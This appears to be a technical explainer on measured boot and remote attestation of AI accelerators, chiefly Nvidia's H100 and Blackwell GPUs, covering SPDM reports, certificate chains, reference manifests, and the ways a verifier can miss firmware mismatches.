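# Firmware measurement mismatches in measured-boot attestation of AI accelerators

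## Measured boot and remote attestation: the basic ideas

Measured boot is a start-up sequence in which a computer, or a component such as an AI accelerator, records a cryptographic hash of each piece of firmware before running it. In remote attestation, the device then signs the recorded hashes and sends them to a verifier, a program or service that compares them with the hashes it expects. The recorded hashes are called measurements, and the expected hashes are called reference values. A few measurements are plain values, such as a version number, rather than hashes. A measurement mismatch occurs when a reported measurement equals none of the reference values allowed for its position in the report.

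AI accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that train and run AI models. Interest in attesting them comes partly from people who protect the models. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI labs that expect attacks by the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask for accelerators with a built-in hardware identity and the ability to attest. They treat stored boot measurements as a way to check remotely that an accelerator started with authorized firmware. Regulators could use the same mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a developer proving facts about a computing job to a regulator without revealing the model or its training data. It calls Nvidia's H100 GPU the most relevant current case because the protected environment is on the accelerator itself, but says that governance use still needs research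 and development.

### Firmware inside an accelerator

Firmware is the software that runs a device's internal processors. Some of it is stored in memory on the chip or the board, and some is loaded by the host computer's driver at start-up. An AI program never deals with most of it, because the program uses the arithmetic cores while other parts of the chip prepare the memory, regulate power, allocate resources and take commands from the host.

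Chip makers give those jobs to small processors scattered around the chip. According to RISC-V (2025), the organisation behind the open processor design of the same name, an Nvidia chip typically contains between 10 and 40 such cores, and Nvidia has written more than 30 control and management applications for them. Splitting the work this way lets Nvidia reuse one processor design and one software stack across many products, and lets engineers isolate programs from one another and verify each separately.

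One of these processors, the GPU System Processor, shows why firmware is worth checking. The host's driver used to set the GPU's control registers directly. Now it sends higher-level commands to the GPU System Processor, which translates them and has full access to the GPU, including its memory, to do so. Modified firmware there would be well placed to copy a model or alter its results without any visible change in the AI program. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that on the H100, a different microcontroller checks Nvidia's signatures on this processor's firmware before launching it.

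### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-384, for instance, produces 48 bytes whether the input is one word or a firmware file of many megabytes. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing even one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as a given file, so 48 bytes can stand in for a whole firmware image. However, a different hash doesn't show what changed or how much, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a planted back door.

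A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key produced the signature and that the data has not changed since. The check does not establish the quality of the data, so signed firmware may still contain a serious flaw that its maker had not noticed when signing it.

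The maker signs firmware with its own key, while the device signs its attestation report, the list of measurements, with a separate attestation key that only the device holds. A verifier also needs evidence that a given public key belongs to a real accelerator. This comes from certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. Certificates form a chain from the maker's top-level key down to the device, and the key in each certificate is used to verify the next.

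### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot and measured boot both start from a root of trust, which is hardware and unchangeable code that one has to assume works correctly because nothing earlier checks it. In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, stores the hash in a protected place, and then runs the next stage whatever the hash is. Erdem (2015) points out in *What’s the Difference between Secure Boot and Measured Boot?* that measured boot can record far more because it never stops the machine. For example, it can cover configuration files, which the maker cannot practically sign because the user writes them.

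Suppose a maker signs and releases version 1 of some firmware, then finds that it has a flaw that lets an attacker take control, and fixes the flaw in version 2. An attacker who can write to the device's flash memory then puts version 1 back. Version 1 hasn't changed since the maker signed it, so its signature is still valid, and secure boot runs it unless the maker has taken steps to block old versions. But its hash differs from version 2's, so a verifier that expects version 2 detects a mismatch.

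Secure boot can be extended with revocation, which gives the device a list of signed programs that it must no longer run. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), which covers ordinary PCs and servers, reports that the response to BlackLotus, a piece of boot-time malware, called for more revoked hashes than many machines had memory to hold. Some older machines had the same problem after an earlier flaw called BootHole. Revocation and measurement are separate features on GPUs too. Nvidia added firmware revocation over its Turing and Ampere generations, and added measured boot only with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

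A verifier on a server has no such shortage of space and can remove version 1 from its list at any time. But measured boot by itself doesn't block any firmware, so version 1 still starts and runs. Its hash is useful only if someone compares it with a reference value and acts on the result. If the verifier's list still includes version 1, the old firmware passes that check too.

The two mechanisms also run independently. The NSA warns administrators not to assume that working attestation means secure boot is on. Secure boot enforces a policy locally and can do almost nothing by itself to prove its state to an outsider. On a PC, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor, can fill that gap by holding a measurement of secure boot's keys and lists. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* notes that many security models use both mechanisms for reasons like this.

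### The parties to an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general model of attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. It sorts the parties by role, and one of its use cases fits accelerators closely. A company wants to run a valuable machine-learning model on hardware that someone else controls. It sends the model encrypted, and its server releases the decryption key only if the hardware passes attestation.

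Here the accelerator is the attester, the device that produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and gives a verdict. The company's key server is the relying party, because it acts on the verdict. The accelerator's maker supplies the reference values. It normally also issues certificates stating that the hardware measures the firmware accurately and keeps its attestation key secret, which makes it what Birkholz and colleagues call an endorser. A company that checks its accelerators this way is therefore trusting the maker about both the firmware and the hardware that reports on it.

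One machine can fill several roles. The relying party may run its own verifier, and a regulator checking a developer's accelerators might well prefer to. The relying party may also reject a device that the verifier approves. An employer may allow only laptops it owns onto its network, even if others of the same brand are healthy, and the owner of a model may want the same restriction for GPUs.

### How the device answers a request

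The verifier and the device need a common language. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) provides one. DMTF is an industry association that writes standards for managing computer hardware, and it published SPDM version 1.4 in May 2025. The SPDM family became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). In SPDM's terms the side that asks is the requester and the device is the responder. A typical exchange goes like this:

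1. The two sides agree on a protocol version, on the features they support and on algorithms, including the hash function for measurements.
2. The requester fetches the device's certificate chain and sends a challenge, which the device answers with a signature to prove that it holds the matching private key. DMTF recommends at least one successful challenge before any request for measurements.
3. The requester asks for measurements. It can ask how many there are, request a single one by its index (its numbered position), or request them all. If it wants a signed answer, it includes a nonce, a random number of 32 bytes.
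4. The device replies with the measurements as a series of blocks in order of index, adds a random number of its own, and signs.
5. The requester checks the signature and then compares the measurements with the expected values.

The signature in step 4 covers more than the measurements. Both sides keep a log of the conversation, which consists of the messages from step 1 followed by every measurement request and every response:

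log = negotiation ∥ request 1 ∥ response 1 ∥ … ∥ request n ∥ response n

The sign ∥ means "joined to". The log includes the last response without its signature. The device signs its copy of the log, and the requester checks that signature against its own copy. If someone between them altered a measurement or the request, the two copies differ and the check fails.

The signed log includes the request and therefore its nonce. A dishonest host cannot save a good report and present it again later, because each new request contains a different nonce. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the hashes it covers may have been stored since the device started.

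Signing takes time, so a requester may send several requests without asking for a signature and have the device sign the whole log at the end. If the two sides exchange another kind of message in between, both restart the log, and the final signature no longer covers the earlier answers. DMTF therefore advises requesters not to use any measurement before they have verified a signature over it.

### What a measurement can record

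Each block begins with four bytes that give the index, the measurement format and the size. In DMTF's own format, one further byte states what kind of thing the device measured and whether the value is a hash or raw data, two bytes give the value's length, and then comes the value itself. With SHA-384 a block for one piece of firmware takes 55 bytes. The standard defines these kinds:

| Code | What the measurement records | Form of the value |
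|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immutable ROM, the start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture | Hash or raw |
| 1 | Mutable firmware | Hash or raw |
| 2 | Hardware configuration, such as straps (electrical connections that set options) | Hash or raw |
| 3 | Firmware configuration, such as a policy setting | Hash or raw |
| 4 | Manifest in a free format, describing the other measurements | Hash or raw |
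| 5 | Debug mode and device mode | Raw |
| 6 | Firmware version number | Normally raw |
| 7 | Firmware security version number | Normally raw |
| 8 | Hash-extend value, a running hash over several items | Hash |
| 9 | Information without security significance, such as boot progress | Raw |
| 10 | Manifest in a structured format | Hash or raw |

A verifier can test a hashed value only for equality, against one reference value or each of a set. With a raw value such as a version number, it can also apply a rule like "7 or later", which doesn't need updating each time the maker issues a release.

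The attestation report should include debug mode because someone with a debugger attached may be able to alter code after the device has hashed it. DMTF distinguishes invasive from non-invasive debugging and lets a device report whether either is active now or has been active since the last reset. It also defines a bit for whether invasive debugging has been active since the device left manufacturing mode. A device may support only some of these states, and it declares which ones it can report.

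The standard is much less definite about which measurement goes at which index. For indices 1 to 239, DMTF sets no requirements for the scope, type or format of what a device reports. Above 239, it reserves a short range and assigns only two indices, 253 to a manifest and 254 to the device mode. One maker may use index 5 for its power-management firmware, and another for a group of configuration registers. The type code in the measurement block may identify index 5 as "mutable firmware" without showing which firmware it covers, or how much of it. A manifest can supply those details, but the standard doesn't define its contents either. Even with full SPDM compliance, a verifier therefore has to learn from the maker what each index means, and a device can leave important code unmeasured.

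### Combining several stages in one value

A device with limited protected storage can fold several measurements into one by means of the hash-extend rule, which TPMs also use. The stored value starts as a string of zeros as long as the hash, and each new item updates it:

new value = hash(old value ∥ new data)

Take a device with two boot stages, A and B. Before A runs, the device computes V₁ = hash(0 ∥ A). Before B runs, it computes V₂ = hash(V₁ ∥ B), and V₂ is the value it reports. Written out in full:

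V₂ = hash(hash(0 ∥ A) ∥ B)

Had B come first, the result would have been hash(hash(0 ∥ B) ∥ A), which is a different number. A toy hash makes this easy to see. Let the "hash" of some digits be the remainder after division by 97, and let A be 41 and B be 58. Starting from 00, the device joins 00 and 41 to get 0041, and the remainder is 41. It then joins 41 and 58 to get 4158, and the remainder is 84. In the other order it goes from 0058 to 58, and from 5841 to 21. The same two pieces of firmware have produced 84 in one order and 21 in the other. (This toy function is useless for security, since anyone can find other digits that give 84. With a real hash function nobody knows how to do that.)

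Order matters because each boot stage determines what happens in the next. "A, then B" and "B, then A" therefore describe different machines, even though the files are identical. An early change also changes the final value. For example, if A becomes 42, the final value is 87, even though B is unchanged.

Software can extend the value in a TPM register but cannot write to the register directly, and only a hardware reset clears it. If an attacker has modified stage A, the device records the modified version before running it. To hide the change, the attacker's code would have to find further data that brings the running hash back to the expected value, which is infeasible for a real hash function. However, the final value does not show an honest operator which stage differed. To find out, the verifier needs a log of the individual items, which it can check by applying the same rule to them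 and comparing the result with the value in the report.

### The argument from a matching report

Together, these pieces support the inference that a chip whose report matches is running approved firmware. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this inference when they propose boot measurements as evidence of authorized firmware, and a key server relies on it when it releases a model. The inference is valid only if five premises hold in addition to good cryptography. If any one of them is false, a chip running modified firmware may be able to return a matching report.

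1. **Honest measuring code.** The code that computed each hash really did hash the firmware that ran next. A modified stage A that escaped measurement could record the published hash of stage B and then run something else. Each stage depends on the one before it in this way, back to the root of trust, which nothing measures.

2. **Full coverage.** Every piece of code and every setting that could change the chip's behaviour in a way that matters goes into some measurement, and the verifier compares that measurement. The maker decides what each measurement includes.

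3. **No change since measurement.** The firmware running now is the firmware that the device hashed. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a device's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence, and that no method of dating the evidence removes this possibility entirely.

4. **The right device.** The report comes from the accelerator that will handle the data. A valid signature shows that a certified attestation key signed the report. The key could belong to a different, unmodified accelerator, or an attacker could have extracted it from the chip that was supposed to keep it.

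5. **Correct reference values.** The verifier's list came from the maker unaltered and contains only firmware that the relying party would accept. An attacker who can edit the list can make modified firmware match it, and a list that nobody has pruned will go on accepting version 1 long after the maker has fixed the flaw.

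## What an Nvidia data-center GPU measures and signs

Whether the five premises hold depends on how a particular chip starts and what it signs. Nvidia's H100 is a good test case because researchers outside the company have analyzed its attestation in detail. This Hopper-generation chip was the first GPU with full confidential computing, the feature from which Nvidia's GPU attestation developed.

Confidential computing aims to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. The customer's software runs in a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. A GPU is outside this protected area and cannot read its memory (Red Hat, 2026). To include one, the customer needs a GPU that supports confidential computing. The customer then has to turn that mode on and encrypt the traffic between CPU and GPU, and should attest the GPU before using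 it.

The machine's owner is a possible attacker. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can control the host's operating system and tamper with traffic on PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. The attacker can also replace the VBIOS (the firmware in flash memory on the GPU board) or remove and reattach the GPU. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring.

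Earlier GPU generations had some of the defences. According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the V100 authenticated its boot firmware and the T4 also encrypted it. Ampere boards added an external microcontroller that checked whether Nvidia had revoked the firmware. A prototype called Ampere Protected Memory supported SPDM, but a reply in the 2024 forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes it as more of a proof of concept.

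### How Gu and colleagues reconstructed the design

Nvidia publishes overviews of this system but leaves out most of the detail. When a developer asked on Nvidia's forum about SEC2, one of the GPU's security processors, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that the name is internal and Nvidia does not document the component further. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University therefore pieced the design together from outside the company and presented the result at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference.

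Some of Nvidia's software is open source, including the kernel driver, which runs inside the confidential VM and controls the GPU. The researchers added code to the driver to trace its calls to the GPU's internal processors. For closed software, such as the libraries that run ordinary GPU programs, they loaded modified libraries alongside it and observed its behaviour indirectly. They obtained real attestation reports and certificates by intercepting the functions that fetch them. They then compared their observations with three Nvidia patent filings and the company's overviews, including Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues (2024), *Creating the First Confidential GPUs*.

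Their test machine had two AMD server processors and eight H100s with VBIOS version 96.00.61.00.01. It did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they assigned a single GPU to a confidential VM. They tested two such VMs, one with driver 550.54.15 and one with 570.86.15. The results therefore cover only one GPU model with one VBIOS version.

The method gives the strongest evidence about messages between the driver and the GPU, because the researchers could record them directly. The evidence about what happens inside the GPU is weaker. The firmware is closed, so the researchers relied heavily on patents, and they note that patent claims use broad, abstract terms to cover many possible designs. The patents describe designs Nvidia considered, which the H100 may or may not use.

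In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU is supposed to hide most control registers from the host. To test this, the researchers used a program to read the whole 16-megabyte register window 4 bytes at a time, first with the mode off and then with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 positions still returned a non-zero value.

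The firewall hides nearly everything, but the researchers could not determine what most of the 1,042 exposed registers do because Nvidia does not publish their functions. The program only read registers, so the experiment does not show which ones the host could still write to.

### From power-on to the first security processor

The H100's boot order comes from a reply on Nvidia's developer forum in 2024, which Gu and colleagues attribute to an Nvidia engineer. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, the engineer gives it roughly as follows:

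external root of trust (if present) → Foundation Security Processor → GPU System Processor → SEC2

The external root of trust is a separate chip on the board, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. The other three are small processors on the GPU chip itself.

On a board with the external chip, that chip starts first. It controls the flash memory and any updates to it, so it also reads and authenticates the contents. It checks and then loads the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), and the FSP's unchangeable boot ROM checks that firmware again. Someone who wrote modified FSP firmware to the flash would have to get it past both checks, or past only the boot ROM's check if the board has no external chip.

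The external chip can also answer SPDM requests itself, reporting on its own state and on the flash contents. It does this out of band, over a management connection that bypasses the host's operating system. The operator of such a board can therefore get a report on the flash that is separate from the GPU's own.

It is partly a matter of taste which of the two chips to call the "root of trust". The engineer prefers the external one because it starts everything else. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, which Wang (2026) submitted in June, calls the FSP the GPU's internal root of trust. A verifier depends on both chips when a board has them.

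The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and runs independently of the host's CPU. It has normally completed its own secure boot by the time the driver loads, and the driver polls a status register until it confirms this.

Some settings also persist across restarts, and software can read and change them through an interface the FSP provides, without updating any firmware. According to the kernel documentation, each setting has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value for later ones. These settings include confidential mode and memory error correction. Two GPUs with identical firmware can therefore behave quite differently, and a report that covered only code could not show the difference.

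An H100 has three confidential-computing modes. It works as an ordinary GPU when confidential computing is off, and all the encryption and firewalls are active when it is on. A developer mode keeps the encryption but reopens the performance counters. Programmers need these counters for tuning, but an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. A mode change takes effect only after a reset, during which the GPU blocks access to its memory until firmware has erased it.

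### Firmware from the flash and from the driver

The VBIOS is stored in flash on the board, and the kernel driver loads further firmware images onto the GPU each time it starts the device. According to the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, the driver-loaded firmware and the fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits on the chip that permanently store keys and settings. The attestation does not directly check the driver that loads the images, despite the name "driver measurements".

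A new driver usually includes new GPU firmware, so administrators can update that firmware without writing to the flash. An ordinary software update can therefore change the hashes in the GPU's report. Nvidia also releases VBIOS and driver versions separately, so a given GPU can have many legitimate combinations of the two.

Different people also control the two routes. In a cloud, the operator has the board and can try to write to its flash, while the driver images are part of the disk image that the customer's confidential VM boots from. Outside confidential computing, the operator may well control both.

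### How the GPU System Processor starts

The GPU System Processor (GSP) gets its firmware by the driver route. There are two images. A small first-stage image, GSP-FMC, prepares the way for the main one, GSP-RM, where RM stands for resource manager. Combining Gu and colleagues' account with the kernel documentation gives this sequence:

1. The driver extracts both images from its files and puts them in ordinary system memory outside the confidential VM's protection. It also works out how much GPU memory the firmware will need.
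2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the address of the first-stage image, its SHA-384 hash, a signature and the public key for checking that signature. The message also gives the location of the start-up parameters.
3. The FSP copies the first-stage image, checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the image.
4. The first-stage code reserves GPU memory, copies the main image into it and checks that the image is authentic and unaltered.
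5. The first-stage code points the GSP at the start of the main image, which then runs.

The host can write to the memory used in step 1, so it can alter either image before the GPU fetches it. The signature check should catch that. The FSP also needs to copy the image before checking it, because otherwise the host could swap in another version between the check and the copy.

The public key in step 2 needs a further check, because anyone can generate a key pair, sign modified firmware and send the matching public key with it. The signature is evidence of Nvidia's approval only if the FSP compares the key with something already stored in the chip. The kernel documentation, a simplified account for driver developers, does not describe this comparison. Nertney states that the GPU verifies that all its firmware is Nvidia's before running it, which would require some such step.

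All of this is secure boot. An old signed image can still pass it, so Nertney treats the attestation report as a separate and critical step, in which the user confirms that the GPU is running the expected versions.

Hopper's procedure is simpler than Ampere's. On an Ampere GPU, the driver has to extract code from the VBIOS and coordinate several stages, some of them on SEC2, before the GSP can run its main image. On Hopper, the FSP replaces those stages with a single exchange of messages.

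SEC2 comes last in the forum's boot order, and the engineer's list implies that the GSP starts it. Gu and colleagues could not confirm how, because that handover happens entirely inside the chip. They could observe more of what SEC2 does once it is running, such as checking and decrypting data and commands from the confidential VM and erasing GPU memory that a program has finished with.

### Which processor signs the report

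Nvidia has given conflicting accounts of which processor produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues found that a talk at the company's 2023 developer conference named the FSP, whereas its patents name SEC2. According to the patents, only SEC2 can access the identity key in the chip's fuses.

The engineer in the forum thread on SEC2 gives a third answer. In this account, the GSP has an SPDM partition that reads the verifier's requests and composes the replies, and a separate attestation partition that signs them.

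Gu and colleagues leave the question open. They suggest that Nvidia moved the function from one processor to another as the design evolved, and argue that the choice between FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security because both are inside the trusted boundary. That argument is reasonable for a customer who has to trust the whole chip anyway, but less satisfactory for someone assessing a newly discovered flaw in one processor's firmware, who needs to know whether an attacker who controls that processor could sign a false report.

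The GSP seems the most likely answer for Hopper, because the engineer was asked specifically about that generation and the certificates also support it. Gu and colleagues themselves link the device's identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM, which is hard to reconcile with a key that only SEC2 can use. But nobody outside Nvidia has settled the question by observing the chip.

### What the report contains

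As the GPU boots, it stores its measurements in dedicated hardware. The engineer describes this as essentially a set of registers whose values the GPU can extend, like the running hash in a TPM. When a verifier requests a report, the GPU reads the stored values and signs them.

According to the documentation for Nvidia's verifier, the report is the measurements response defined in the SPDM 1.1 standard. Google Cloud, whose API has a field for the same report, also refers to version 1.1.0. The current version of the standard is 1.4, and an Nvidia GPU may not provide every type of measurement listed there.

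Gu and colleagues found 64 measurement records in the report. Each holds a hash of measured firmware or configuration. If every record held a SHA-384 hash in the 55-byte layout described earlier, the set would take 3,520 bytes.

The 64 records don't necessarily correspond to 64 pieces of firmware. A single record can combine several items using the hash-extend rule, and other records contain settings.

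A block that SPDM calls opaque data follows the records. The standard leaves its contents to the manufacturer, and Nvidia uses it to identify the driver and VBIOS versions. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* gives the examples 550.90.07 for the driver and 96.00.9F.00.01 for the VBIOS. The verifier needs the versions to find the right reference values.

The signature also covers this block, but someone who modified a VBIOS could leave its version string unchanged. Detecting the change would then require a hash.

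### The chain of certificates

On the H100, the chain from Nvidia's root to the attestation key has five certificates, which Gu and colleagues extracted:

| Certificate | What signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own key | A local copy, which replaces the one from the driver |
| Model | The root key | The driver |
| Provisioner | The model key | The driver |
| Device identity | The provisioner key | The GPU |
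| Attestation | The device identity key | The GPU |

The device identity key is unique to each chip. Nertney writes that Nvidia burns the private key into the H100's fuses during manufacture, keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. Outsiders can't verify that the other copies were destroyed, and anyone who held a surviving copy could impersonate that GPU.

The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it generates at each full reset from a secret fused into the chip and certain firmware measurements. Nvidia cannot certify this key at the factory, so the GPU's identity key signs a certificate for it.

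The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because the driver might be compromised. If the verifier accepted the driver's copy, a malicious driver could generate its own root key and use it to certify a false chain with valid signatures throughout. The verifier rejects such a chain because the chain's root doesn't match its own copy.

The verifier also contacts an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. A secure site with no outside connection cannot reach that service. Nertney says Nvidia will provide for local verification at such sites, but warns that locally stored revocation data may be out of date.

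Even if every check passes, a GPU in confidential mode is not available for work until the user, or the software managing the machines, explicitly sets it to a ready state, according to Nvidia's documentation for its attestation software. Because the GPU does not verify its own report, a poorly written or compromised program in the confidential VM could mark it ready despite a mismatch.

### What changed with Blackwell and Rubin

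Nvidia kept the attestation process for a single GPU the same in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the software, verification steps and form of the results are identical, so an operator can use the same code for both.

The bigger changes are in the links between GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Hopper mode in which one confidential VM uses all eight GPUs in a server, but the GPUs exchange unencrypted traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and allows up to eight GPUs in a confidential VM.

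On Hopper, software encrypts data and passes it between the CPU and GPU through a shared area of memory. With a compatible CPU and suitable firmware, Blackwell can instead use encryption built into the PCIe link and skip the shared area, which is faster.

It is less clear whether the boot chain changed. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver's code that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can start the GSP much as the FSP does. According to the kernel documentation, which covers Hopper and Blackwell together, SEC2 plays no part. Both accounts can be right if the code supports more than one route and the route used depends on the Blackwell product or the driver. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, so their point about Blackwell rests only on their reading of the driver's code.

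Rubin, which follows Blackwell, is Nvidia's third GPU generation with confidential computing. In a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented attestation for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system in which a verifier has to assess dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as a single unit. The new difficulty is that even if every device's report passes verification, the reports do not establish that the devices are all in the same rack. Nertney and Gilson list binding separate components into one trusted system among the problems they have met.

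### Availability, and GPUs outside confidential mode

Nvidia opened confidential computing on the H100 to early users in July 2023 and made it generally available for single GPUs in early 2024, with version 12.4 of CUDA, its programming platform. The feature requires a CPU that can run confidential VMs, such as one with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Nvidia's release notes for its 580 software series list single-GPU confidential computing on the B200, a Blackwell GPU, as generally available.

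For the first few years, attesting an Nvidia GPU in practice meant putting it in confidential mode. This made attestation less useful to an AI lab that only wanted to check the firmware across its own machines, since the lab would have had to set up confidential VMs and accept the overhead of encrypting traffic.

Newer GPUs can now be attested without confidential computing. Version 1.0.0 of Nvidia's attestation software, which Nvidia dates to January 2026, still required a confidential VM. The documentation for version 1.1.1, from February, added the new option under the name general GPU attestation. A library called Corelib is one way to collect the evidence. It communicates with the GPU's firmware over SPDM and retrieves the report and certificates. Nvidia lists Blackwell as the only architecture Corelib supports.

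It is less clear whether Hopper GPUs can be attested outside confidential mode. The attestation software can also collect evidence through Nvidia's general management library, but its documentation does not list the GPUs for which this works outside confidential mode. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, also verifies GPU integrity, using technology from confidential computing. According to *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a glossary entry by the vendor Saturn Cloud, the service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The safest assumption is that an operator can attest Blackwell in either mode but needs confidential mode for an H100.

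A report from a GPU in ordinary use also supports a weaker conclusion, because the firewall that hid nearly all the registers in Gu and colleagues' experiment is off. The signature protects the measurements just as well, but an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory directly, even after the GPU has signed a matching report.

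## Reference values and how a verifier finds a mismatch

A GPU's signed hashes are useful only if the verifier has the expected values to compare them with. Nvidia publishes these reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). For each GPU, the verifier needs one RIM for the installed driver version, whose package includes GPU firmware, and another for the VBIOS version.

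According to Nvidia's *RIM Introduction*, the company generates RIM files as part of its driver and VBIOS builds. The reference values therefore come from the same process as the firmware. They can expose a change made after the build, but if an attacker had planted a back door in the source code beforehand, the RIM would list the hash of the compromised version.

### What a RIM file contains

Nvidia distributes the files from its own server, the RIM Service. As IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* explains, a user can ask the service for a list of the available identifiers and then request the file for any one of them. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives two examples of identifiers:

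- NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05
- NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001

In the first, GH100 is the chip used in the H100 and 535.104.05 is the driver version. The last part of the second is VBIOS version 96.00.5E.00.01 without its dots, and the numbers before it identify the board and chip variant. Two boards for which these numbers differ therefore need different VBIOS files, even if they share a driver file.

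The guide includes a shortened sample for a Blackwell chip, the GB100, with driver 590.16. It is an XML file with a header that identifies the product and version, a list of measurements, and Nvidia's signature with the certificates for checking it. Each entry in the list has these fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| index | 1 | Position of the measurement in the GPU's report |
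| name | Measurement_1 | A generic label |
| active | False | Whether this file supplies a reference value for the index |
| alternatives | 1 | How many values the entry allows |
| Hash0 | Zeros | The first allowed value |
| size | 48 | Length in bytes, which fits SHA-384 |

Nvidia's guide does not define "active" and "alternatives", so readers have to infer their meaning from the names and from how the verifier works. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier compares each measurement with a set of allowed values, which explains the count of alternatives. A single release might legitimately produce two hashes at one index, for example because boards differ in a setting.

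Allowing alternative values makes the check slightly looser than it looks, because the verifier tests each index separately and does not check that the values belong together. If three entries allow two values each, the verifier accepts 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, even if Nvidia tested only two of them.

The evidence strongly suggests that the verifier skips inactive GPU entries, though the guides don't say this outright either. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software defines a conflict as an index that is active in both RIMs, so both files can contain an entry for the same index as long as at least one is inactive. The inactive entries in the sample also contain only zeros, so practically every GPU would fail if the verifier compared its measurements against them. For network devices, Nvidia (2026) explicitly tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has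 no reference value.

If an index is inactive in both files, the GPU still reports and signs a value there, but the verifier doesn't compare it with anything, so a change to whatever that index records would not cause a mismatch. The verifier may therefore make far fewer than 64 comparisons for a report with 64 measurements.

### The verifier's checks in order

An operator can run the verifier inside the confidential VM or send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. Local verification can still depend on Nvidia. For example, the local version of the Nvidia verifier in Intel's attestation service gets its RIMs and certificate status from Nvidia (Intel, 2026).

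The source code that Nvidia published for version 2.6.3 of its local verifier numbers 30 checks from 0 to 29. The comparison of hashes is the last. In outline, the verifier does the following:

1. **Collect the evidence.** It confirms that a GPU is present and of a supported architecture, fetches the report and reads the measurements from it.
2. **Check the GPU's certificates.** It verifies the certificate chain and asks Nvidia about revocations. The reply has to contain a fresh nonce too, so that nobody can replay an old "good" answer.
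3. **Check the nonce and versions.** The nonce in the report must be the one the verifier sent. The driver and VBIOS versions in the report must also equal those that the driver gives separately.
4. **Check the report's signature**, using the public key in the attestation certificate.
5. **Authenticate the driver RIM.** It looks up the file by version, checks its format and version, verifies its certificates and signature, and asks whether Nvidia has revoked the certificates.
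6. **Authenticate the VBIOS RIM** in the same way.
7. **Look for conflicts.** If both RIMs have an active entry at the same index, the verifier has no rule for choosing between them and reports an error.
8. **Compare the measurements**, index by index.

The verifier can safely check the nonce before the signature because it approves the GPU only after both checks pass. An attacker could write any nonce into an unsigned report, but the report would still fail the signature check.

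A log from January 2024 in the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100* shows the same order on a real H100. The verifier accepts the certificates, then the nonce, then the signature. It fetches and verifies the RIMs for driver 535.104.05 and VBIOS 96.00.74.00.1a, finds that all the measurements match, and reports that the GPU is in the expected state.

The verifier compares the two lists only after authenticating both, so an earlier failure can prevent the comparison. For instance, if the driver RIM fails verification, version 2.6.3 raises an error and quits. The operator then knows that attestation failed, but not whether the firmware hashes were right.

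### Old firmware can match its own RIM

The verifier chooses the RIM according to the version in the GPU's report. If an attacker puts back a flawed version 1 of some firmware, the GPU reports version 1, the verifier fetches the RIM for version 1, and the hashes match because the reference values are correct for that version. A match alone therefore does not show that the version is still safe to use.

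There are two ways to catch the old version. Nvidia can revoke the certificate behind its RIM. According to Nvidia's troubleshooting guide, a revoked RIM certificate is a sign that the driver or VBIOS is no longer usable. The relying party can also set its own minimum version. The verifier's claims include the driver and VBIOS versions, so a key server can refuse to release a model to a GPU with an old VBIOS even though every measurement matches.

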